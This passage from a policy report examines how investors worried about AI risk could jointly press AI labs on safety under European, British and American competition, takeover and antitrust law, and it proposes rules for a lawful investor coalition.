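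Dutch energy companies tried to justify a similar agreement to close several coal power plants together, but the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, found that the harm to consumers outweighed the environmental benefit, according to DWF's *CMA publishes new guidance on cooperation between competitors for environmental agreements* (2023). One difficulty with such plans is that Europe caps total emissions from power stations, so if one company pollutes less, another can use the permits it frees up. The same problem could arise in AI if a lab that paused rented its unused computing power to a rival.

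The ACM later proposed counting benefits to society as a whole, but in October 2023 it adopted the Commission's narrower approach, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes final Green Agreements Guidance* (2023). Unlike the Commission, which also gives advice, the ACM promises not to fine companies for plans it has informally approved (Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*).

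### What Britain allows investors to do

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition and the same four conditions for exemption. In October 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, published guidance on environmental agreements that covers shareholders directly.

As Simmons & Simmons explain, the CMA thinks shareholders in one company are unlikely to break competition law by agreeing to vote for environmental policies or to lobby the company together. Shareholders may also press several competing companies, if they ask for something that the CMA's guidance would let those companies agree on themselves, such as withdrawing an unsustainable product.

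The British guidance is much more permissive than the American agencies' position in Texas v. BlackRock, but it might not have protected the asset managers. Under the guidance, withdrawing a product is low-risk only if it doesn't raise prices or reduce quality or choice, and the American states allege that coal prices rose by more than 20%.

For climate agreements, the CMA also relaxes the fair-share rule by counting the benefits to all UK consumers, not only those who buy the product. If Britain accounts for 3% of both the cost and the benefit of the three labs' delay, British customers lose $15 million and Britain as a whole gains an expected $300 million. The customers receive 1% of that gain, or $3 million. The ordinary rule would compare their $15 million loss with their $3 million gain, while the climate rule would compare it with the full $300 million.

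AI risk doesn't currently qualify. The guidance covers environmental aims but not broader social ones such as working conditions, according to Stephenson Harwood's *A green light or a cautious approach*. The CMA would therefore judge an AI safety agreement under its general rules. The CMA justifies the climate rule by the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change" (quoted in Oxera's *Green agreements*). A risk of mass casualties is also exceptional, but the CMA can measure a climate agreement against Parliament's legal target for cutting emissions, and there is no such target for AI risk.

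The guidance is also more permissive than American law about agreements to withhold money. It says agreements not to support fossil fuel projects may qualify for an exemption, according to a law firm's memo on LexBlog. Investors who agreed not to fund an AI lab couldn't rely on this, but they could cite it to show that British law doesn't prohibit every agreement to withhold funding.

### Asking the CMA for advice

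Businesses, trade associations and campaign groups can ask the CMA for informal advice on an environmental agreement before they make it. If they disclose everything relevant, the CMA won't fine them even if it later decides the agreement was illegal. As Simmons & Simmons point out, this doesn't protect them from private lawsuits or from authorities in other countries. The CMA also normally publishes a summary of the plan, which a coalition's opponents will probably read.

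One request came from the conservation charity WWF-UK, which wanted supermarkets to commit jointly to getting more of their suppliers to set climate targets (Slaughter and May, *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers*). That is quite similar to investors pressing companies for safety plans, although supermarkets can put more pressure on a supplier than a small shareholder can put on a lab.

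In January 2026 the CMA gave its fourth opinion, on a scheme through which businesses jointly pay for greener farming (Ashurst (2026)). It didn't expect to take action if the organisers met certain conditions. The CMA's *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme* includes the concern that the company running the scheme might help the participants coordinate. The secretariat of an AI coalition would raise the same concern if it met with several labs.

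For other agreements, the CMA offers much less. *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025) gives an email address for businesses that have held back from working together because they are unsure about the law, but the CMA warns that it probably can't act in every case. It especially wants to hear from businesses in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, which include digital technology and finance. A group of funds that wanted to ask several labs for outside testing could reasonably write in. But in its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026), the CMA promises to support "legitimate, pro-growth collaboration", and a plan to slow down AI would not fit that description well.

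Hanawalt and Fitch note that competition authorities in Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have also endorsed some cooperation on sustainability. Japan's Fair Trade Commission published guidelines in 2023, but like Britain's, they concern the environment.

### When voting together means buying the company

European takeover law creates a risk for investors who act together that American law doesn't. An investor that gains control of a listed company usually has to offer to buy everyone else's shares at a fair price. Most EU countries set the threshold for control at around 30% of the votes, and they add together the holdings of investors who are "acting in concert", meaning cooperating to gain control.

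Suppose three funds own 12%, 11% and 8% of a listed European AI company, 31% in total, and agree to replace its board. In some countries they would immediately have to bid for the other 69%, while in others they would have to bid only if one of them then bought more shares.

National regulators have agreed on a list of activities that don't by themselves amount to acting in concert. The list appears in ESMA's *Information on shareholder cooperation and acting in concert* (2019), from the European Securities and Markets Authority. Where national company law allows it, shareholders may:

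- discuss with each other what to raise with the board;
- make joint representations to the board about the company's policies or actions;
- use their legal rights to call a special meeting, add items to an agenda or propose resolutions;
- agree to vote the same way on a particular resolution, for example on directors' pay, share issues, dividends, auditors, or a policy on the environment or social responsibility.

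A joint resolution asking a company to follow a recognised AI safety code would fit the last item. However, regulators can look at the wider facts, and engaging in a listed activity does not protect investors who are really seeking control.

The last two items exclude the appointment of directors, because countries treat it differently. Regulators consider how many directors the investors support, how closely the investors and directors are connected, and whether the balance of power on the board would change. *Acting in Concert*, from the corporate governance research network ECGI, criticizes the list for settling the uncontroversial cases and leaving out harder ones such as joint slates of directors.

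Britain's Takeover Panel takes a similar approach, with a threshold of 30%. It doesn't normally treat voting together on a particular resolution as acting in concert, but it presumes that shareholders are acting in concert if they jointly demand, or threaten to demand, a vote on directors in order to control the board. Agreeing to act together doesn't trigger a bid, but buying more shares afterwards can.

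These rules protect shareholders in European and British companies, so they shouldn't affect a coalition pressing Anthropic or OpenAI. They would matter more if a European lab such as Mistral listed its shares. An investor pressing both American and European companies also has to deal with the American rules on disclosing a group, which can apply at 5% ownership.

EU law may become clearer. Eurosif, which represents sustainable investors, has asked the EU to state that collective engagement isn't by itself acting in concert, and to create a voluntary stewardship code. The Commission consulted on changes to the EU's shareholder rights law until May 2026 and planned to propose legislation in the last quarter of the year, according to ECGI's *From SRD II to SRD III* (2026).

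### Codes that encourage joint engagement

Britain and Japan both have official stewardship codes, which set out how institutional investors should oversee the companies they invest in. Signing is voluntary, and investors who sign report on what they have done.

The previous British code had a separate principle asking signatories to take part in collaborative engagement where necessary. The current code, in force since January 2026, instead treats collaboration as one way of engaging with companies. Britain also has a body for organising joint engagement, the Investor Forum, which an industry working group announced in late 2013 (Gibson Dunn, 2014). Japan's code, revised in June 2025, describes joint engagement as an important option alongside private dialogue.

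Neither code excuses a breach of competition law, but a British or Japanese fund, unlike an American one, could cite an official code to explain why it joined a coalition. That would help if a plaintiff called its membership evidence of a conspiracy.

### Can foreign funds stay beyond American law?

Suppose a Dutch, a British and a Japanese pension fund meet in London and agree to press Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to release fewer models. The agreement might well be illegal in Europe, since the labs sell their models there. American law would also apply if the agreement harmed competition in the United States.

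The most relevant case is *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). American states and private plaintiffs alleged that reinsurers in London, who insure other insurers, had agreed to refuse certain kinds of American business unless American insurers changed their policies, in particular by reducing cover for pollution. The reinsurers argued that British law allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let the claims against them proceed, holding that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States.

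The Court saw no real conflict between the two countries' laws, because Britain hadn't required the reinsurers to do anything that American law forbade. Approval from the CMA would therefore be a weak defence in an American court, since it would show only that the funds were allowed to act together in Britain, not that they were required to.

Under a 1982 statute, the Sherman Act applies to conduct in foreign trade only if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce. The funds could argue that their effect wasn't direct, because each lab made its own decision after receiving their letter. Appeals courts disagree about how closely the conduct and its effect must be connected. The argument may not arise for funds that meet a lab's managers in San Francisco, since they have acted partly in the United States.

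In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court held that foreign customers can't use American antitrust law to recover losses that are independent of any harm in the United States. A German company that paid more for Lab A's model in Germany would probably have to sue in Europe, but Lab A's American customers could still claim triple damages.

An American court also needs authority over the defendants. If investors wrote to three American companies asking them to change what they sell, the court would probably have that authority for a claim about the letters. A plaintiff who won would then look for property in the United States to collect from, and shareholders in American labs own some by definition. A large pension fund probably owns far more, because American companies make up over half the value of the world's stock markets.

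A law passed in 1980 gives British funds some protection at home by stopping British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, but it can't protect a fund's American shares. Foreign governments' investment funds could claim immunity from American courts, but the immunity has an exception for commercial activity, which probably includes managing a portfolio of shares.

Some foreign firms also have large American businesses. PIMCO, which left Climate Action 100+ in 2024, belongs to the German insurer Allianz. State officials could threaten PIMCO's business with public clients over something Allianz did in Munich. Moving a membership abroad doesn't remove the legal risk either, since the states sued BlackRock after it had moved its own.

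A foreign pension fund with no American clients or subsidiaries has a political advantage because Texas has no money invested with it to withdraw. The fund could press the labs for safety plans or outside testing with little fear of being blacklisted. But if it asked them to develop less, it would face much the same antitrust claims as an American fund.

The labs have to follow competition law in every country where they sell. If Congress passed the 2026 bill and the labs then agreed to pause, the exemption would protect them and their investors only from American antitrust law. The European Commission could still fine them under Article 101, and the CMA could act under British law. The labs would be safer if governments in each place ordered the pause, because companies generally aren't liable under Article 101 for an agreement that public authorities compelled them to make.

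## How could an investor coalition on AI risk be organised within the law?

An investor coalition on AI risk could probably operate lawfully in the United States if its members agreed only on what to ask about safety processes and disclosure. Each member would have to decide alone how to vote, where to invest and what to do if a lab refused. Coalitions on AI ethics already work roughly like this. They have persuaded many technology companies to publish more, but the largest American ones have mostly ignored them. Most of the legal safeguards also weaken joint pressure by removing the promises that give it force.

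### Joint action on AI so far

The main investor coalition on AI is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that scores companies on social issues, set it up in September 2022. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition began with 32 investors, who managed $6.9 trillion and asked 44 companies to publish their ethical principles for AI. By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, led by Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International, and 14 civil society groups had also joined.

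In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), investors asked for disclosures that don't limit what a company sells. They wanted each company to disclose its AI principles, who oversees AI, how it applies the principles to its products, and how it assesses AI's effects, especially on human rights.

Of the 44 companies, 19 published principles within about 18 months. Some told the coalition privately that investor pressure had started or sped up the work. But this was in the months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies had many other reasons to write an AI policy. The organisation reporting the results also runs the coalition.

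By late 2025, 52 of 76 companies had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Among the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft took an active part. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta gave cursory replies or none. Because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, its response is discouraging for investors who hope to influence that lab by letter.

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) works more through shareholder proposals, which several members can sponsor together. Its members, who include religious bodies, unions and pension funds, manage over $4 trillion. ICCR's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026) classes ten of its 415 proposals as being about AI. In one, shareholders ask Alphabet for formal oversight of how it develops and deploys AI. When the guide was published, members had negotiated 33 agreements with companies, and companies planned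 to leave 84 proposals off their ballots.

Shareholders in the United States and Canada filed about 55 AI proposals in 2024 and 2025 (Makinde and Lee, 2026, *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*). A proposal at Meta on misinformation from generative AI won 53.6% of the independent vote, which excludes shares held by insiders. A proposal at Alphabet on the human rights effects of its targeted advertising won 37.7% of the independent vote but only 14.3% of the total, because insiders hold shares with extra votes.

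Sponsors of shareholder proposals sometimes get more by withdrawing them in exchange for an agreement with the company. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, did this with proposals on AI transparency at Disney and Comcast. Such a deal is a contract, and its terms determine the antitrust risk. A promise to publish a report is harmless, but a sponsor who obtained matching promises from three labs to delay their models could be found to have organised an illegal agreement among them, as Toys "R" Us was with toy makers.

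The Investor Alliance for Human Rights organises joint letters. In one campaign, nearly 80 investment groups with more than $6 trillion in assets pressed 26 technology and telecoms companies to improve their human rights policies, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Investors with $6T in assets press the tech sector*.

### Is there a coalition on catastrophic risk?

By early December 2026, no investor coalition devoted to catastrophic AI risk appeared to exist. Antitrust law may have discouraged some investors, but most don't seem to have been interested. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked a credit analyst at S&P whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and he replied: "They're not looking at, you know, does this company end civilization?" Peck also found that some people in finance thought the danger might increase AI sales, since companies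 and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

Responsible investors are more worried. According to Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, 66% of those polled at a Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) event thought AI risk had at least as much downside over the next five years as climate risk. But the question wasn't limited to catastrophe, and people who attend PRI events aren't typical investors.

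The nearest thing to a campaign came from one organisation, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds. On 10 November 2026, it urged caution over Anthropic's public offering and asked two of the banks selling the shares, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale. Anthropic listed nine days later. Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a separate statement against Anthropic that month (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*), but the best-known signatories were scientists and technologists rather than fund managers.

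### Rules for a safer coalition

Suppose the six pension funds in the earlier example, which own shares in Labs A, B and C, decide to start a coalition. They could adopt the following rules.

| Rule | Legal reason | What the funds give up |
|---|---|---|
| Each fund votes, buys and sells as it chooses | Makes it harder to prove an agreement, or a "group" under securities law | A reliable block of votes |
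| Nobody has to escalate when a lab refuses | Leaves the lab free to make its own decision | A credible threat |
| Requests cover process and disclosure, never quantities or release dates | The labs compete as hard as before | Direct influence over the pace of development |
| The funds talk to each lab separately | Makes a hub-and-spoke agreement less likely | The chance to broker a deal |
| Nobody passes one lab's confidential plans to another | Rivals could use them to coordinate | Knowing what the other labs would accept |
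| Strategic investors can't join | A competitor could profit from any restraint | The influence of the labs' suppliers |
| A lawyer attends joint meetings, and someone keeps accurate minutes | The lawyer can stop a risky discussion, and the minutes show what members agreed | Money and some frankness |
| Public reasons concern each lab's long-term value | Supports the funds' duties to savers and gives them a lawful motive | Some of the moral appeal |

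Investors can still ask difficult questions under the rule about process. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the lab missed a revenue target. The funds could ask Lab A who can stop a release and whether that person has ever done so when sales were behind plan. They would then learn, without asking for a delay, whether the lab's safety policy has any force.

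To keep the talks with each lab separate, a different fund could lead each set of talks, and nobody who met Lab A's managers would meet Lab B's or Lab C's. A small fund with one AI specialist should therefore lead talks with only one lab.

The information the funds share with each other matters as much. The ethical AI coalition gives its investors a shared platform that tracks progress at each company, and the Alliance hopes to encourage knowledge exchange "among the companies themselves". Sharing knowledge about how to write an ethics policy is harmless. A platform on frontier labs should hold only public information and a note of which labs have replied. It could record that Lab A hasn't answered the investors' question about board oversight, but not that Lab A might delay its spring model. If the lab is listed, a fund that learned of the possible delay in confidence and then traded the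 shares could also face an insider trading claim.

The six funds could keep strategic investors out by copying a rule from the ethical AI coalition. That coalition admits anyone committed to acting on the issue except "real-economy companies", according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*. The funds should make clear that their rule also covers the investment arms of companies such as Google and Nvidia.

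The coalition should probably avoid recommending votes as well. In November 2025, ICCR, United Church Funds and Ceres sued to stop Texas from enforcing its new law on proxy advice. ICCR thinks the law could also affect nonprofits, asset managers and law firms.

Courts generally protect only legal advice, so having a lawyer in the room doesn't make a meeting confidential. Members should expect a plaintiff to read their notes one day, as Vanguard's settlement showed. They should still keep good minutes, which may be the best evidence that a conversation was innocent.

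The funds' public reasons have to be true. If the funds wrote only about sales in their letters but about human extinction in their emails, a plaintiff would call the letters a pretext. But the two worries overlap. One chief investment officer told Peck that he was much less worried about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures, and pointed to CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after a faulty software update. The controls that would prevent a smaller accident like this at Lab A might also prevent a catastrophe, so the funds can honestly give both reasons.

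It is also legally safer for an investor to justify a request by the company's own profits than by the returns on the investor's whole portfolio. Columbia Law School points out that the federal agencies, in their brief in Texas v. BlackRock, accepted that an investor may even press a company to leave one market for a more profitable one. An investor who wants Lab A to hold back to help Labs B and C does not have this defence.

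### Why disclaimers didn't end the Texas case

Investor bodies usually put some statement of independence in their documents, often close to language that points the other way.

| Body | Words that help its members | Words a plaintiff might quote |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action 100+ | Members are "independent fiduciaries" | Lead investors hold meetings "to encourage alignment" |
| PRI | Commitments apply "where consistent with our fiduciary responsibilities" | "We will work together to enhance our effectiveness" |
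| ICCR | ICCR "cannot accept any shareholder's proxy card", the form used to vote | Shareholders have the "freedom to express a collective voice" |
| Ethical AI coalition | A member praised the "flexibility to engage individually or collaboratively" | The coalition's levers include "collective pressure" |

These texts serve different purposes. Climate Action 100+ wrote its warnings with competition law in mind. ICCR's disclaimer mostly concerns securities law and investment advice, so it would help little in an antitrust case. The PRI's wording protects a signatory's duty to its clients but doesn't commit the signatory to deciding alone.

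Even a well-written antitrust clause couldn't have ended Texas v. BlackRock at the first stage. Such a clause is evidence of what members intended, but Judge Kernodle had to draw reasonable inferences in the states' favour, and he relied on what the managers had allegedly done. If a promise to act independently could defeat such allegations, any cartel could protect itself by including one in its rules.

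Independence also answers only part of the case, because a manager acting alone can still violate Section 7.

The coalitions' other documents also caused trouble, because Kernodle sometimes read an optional coal measure as a requirement. A coalition on AI should leave out of its documents any option that it couldn't defend as a demand on every lab. If a guide for members listed "ask the lab to stop training larger models" as one of ten ideas, a plaintiff would quote that one.

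The disclaimers may still help later in the case. Kernodle had already refused to treat membership as direct proof of a conspiracy, and at trial the managers can argue that they acted as independently as they promised. Columbia Law School cites Ken Buck, a former Republican congressman, who noted that shareholders hadn't voted out any manager of the coal companies during the period the complaint covers. The six funds would be in a stronger position if they sometimes voted differently from one another and each recorded its reasons at the time.

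### What the safeguards cost

Joint pressure works partly because members commit themselves to it. Suppose the six funds hold 14% of the votes at Lab A and are unhappy with its chair. If they had promised each other to oppose the chair, Lab A would expect to lose all 14%. If each fund decides separately and has an even chance of voting against, the chance that all six do so is only 1 in 64, and Lab A might well ignore them.

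At the labs that founders control, this loss is smaller than it looks, because the funds couldn't have won the vote anyway.

Giving up coordination between the labs is a much bigger loss. Each lab is afraid to slow down alone, and this was the best reason for investors to act together. Funds that talk to each lab separately, and never mention what the others might do, can't remove that fear. They can still share the cost of an expert whom none of them could afford alone, and ask better questions. But they will mostly improve each lab's practices, with little effect on how fast the labs develop AI.

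OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much stronger investor pressure can be. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the board dismissed Sam Altman, then saw him return four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The investors didn't appoint the board, but OpenAI needed their money and its employees' work. A coalition that promises never to withhold anything gives up that kind of influence. In this case, however, investors used it to overrule the board that was meant to oversee the company.

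Investors can escalate in some ways within the rules. After the largest companies ignored the ethical AI coalition, the World Benchmarking Alliance recommended publicly naming companies that don't respond, seeking formal talks with boards and filing shareholder proposals. Naming a lab that hasn't replied is a statement of fact, and one fund can file a proposal without the others. The Alliance also suggested that investors and campaign groups work in parallel without coordinating directly, warning that direct coordination "can backfire in a regulatory setting hostile to many forms of collective pressure".

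This gentler approach may not achieve much. A Canadian group that had tried to hold banks and large polluters to their net-zero promises concluded that investor pressure "only works at the margins", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Pressure on AI labs seems likely to be similarly limited, at least when a request would cost a lab a lot of money.

### Acting alone, supporting evaluators or asking for a law

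A fund that acts alone and in public avoids Section 1, as long as it doesn't arrange a deal between labs. It can publish its own voting policy, and other funds can copy that policy without speaking to the first fund. San Francisco's and Vermont's public pension funds were the first in the United States to add AI oversight to their voting policies, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). None of the 25 largest American asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds mentioned AI in their policies.

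However, San Francisco's fund generally won't vote against directors over AI unless poor oversight has already caused shareholders material harm. Waiting for harm may be sensible with biased hiring software, but it makes little sense with a catastrophe. The British pension fund Railpen also considers harm to society, but it too wants evidence of "egregious social impact" before voting against a director. A fund worried about catastrophic risk would need a policy that applied earlier, for example when a lab released a model without completing the tests it had promised.

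Supporting outside evaluators may work better on the largest companies, which apparently find a public score harder to ignore than a private letter. In the ethical AI campaign, 19 companies dealt only with the World Benchmarking Alliance's researchers, and 17 dealt only with the investors. The first group had about twice the average revenue of the second, mainly because the first included a few very large cloud companies.

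The six funds could each pay for an independent evaluator's research on the labs and use the results as they liked. They would have less say over what it investigated, and they would have to justify the cost to their savers as useful research. Officials could also subpoena the evaluator, as Florida did with climate standard-setters. But the funds wouldn't need to agree on any demand, and the evaluator could publish comparisons of the labs that would be risky for investors to make in private meetings.

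Investors have the most freedom when they ask for legislation, because the law protects joint lobbying even for rules that would reduce competition. They can agree to support a particular bill and share the costs, but a similar agreement on what to demand from the labs would be legally risky. In February 2023, 149 investors with $1.6 trillion in assets recommended changes to the European Union's proposed AI Act, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing the Significant Human Rights Risks Inherent in AI* (2023).

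Few investors have done the same for frontier AI. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, of the PRI, found that investors were largely absent from the United Nations' first global meeting on AI governance. They think early input could be unusually influential because so few countries have rules yet. The PRI is considering how to support members who want to take part.

The funds could start by backing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition in which AI company employees asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Investors can safely endorse that request because the law protects lobbying. One signatory, John Schulman, added that he would like labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. If investors helped the labs act on his suggestion through an agreement to slow down, they would lose the protection for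 lobbying.

Lobbying is slow, and it could still annoy state officials who want more investment in AI. A fund would also have to explain to its savers why it was spending their money on a campaign. But a law could make every lab pause at once, which six pension funds could not lawfully arrange by letter.
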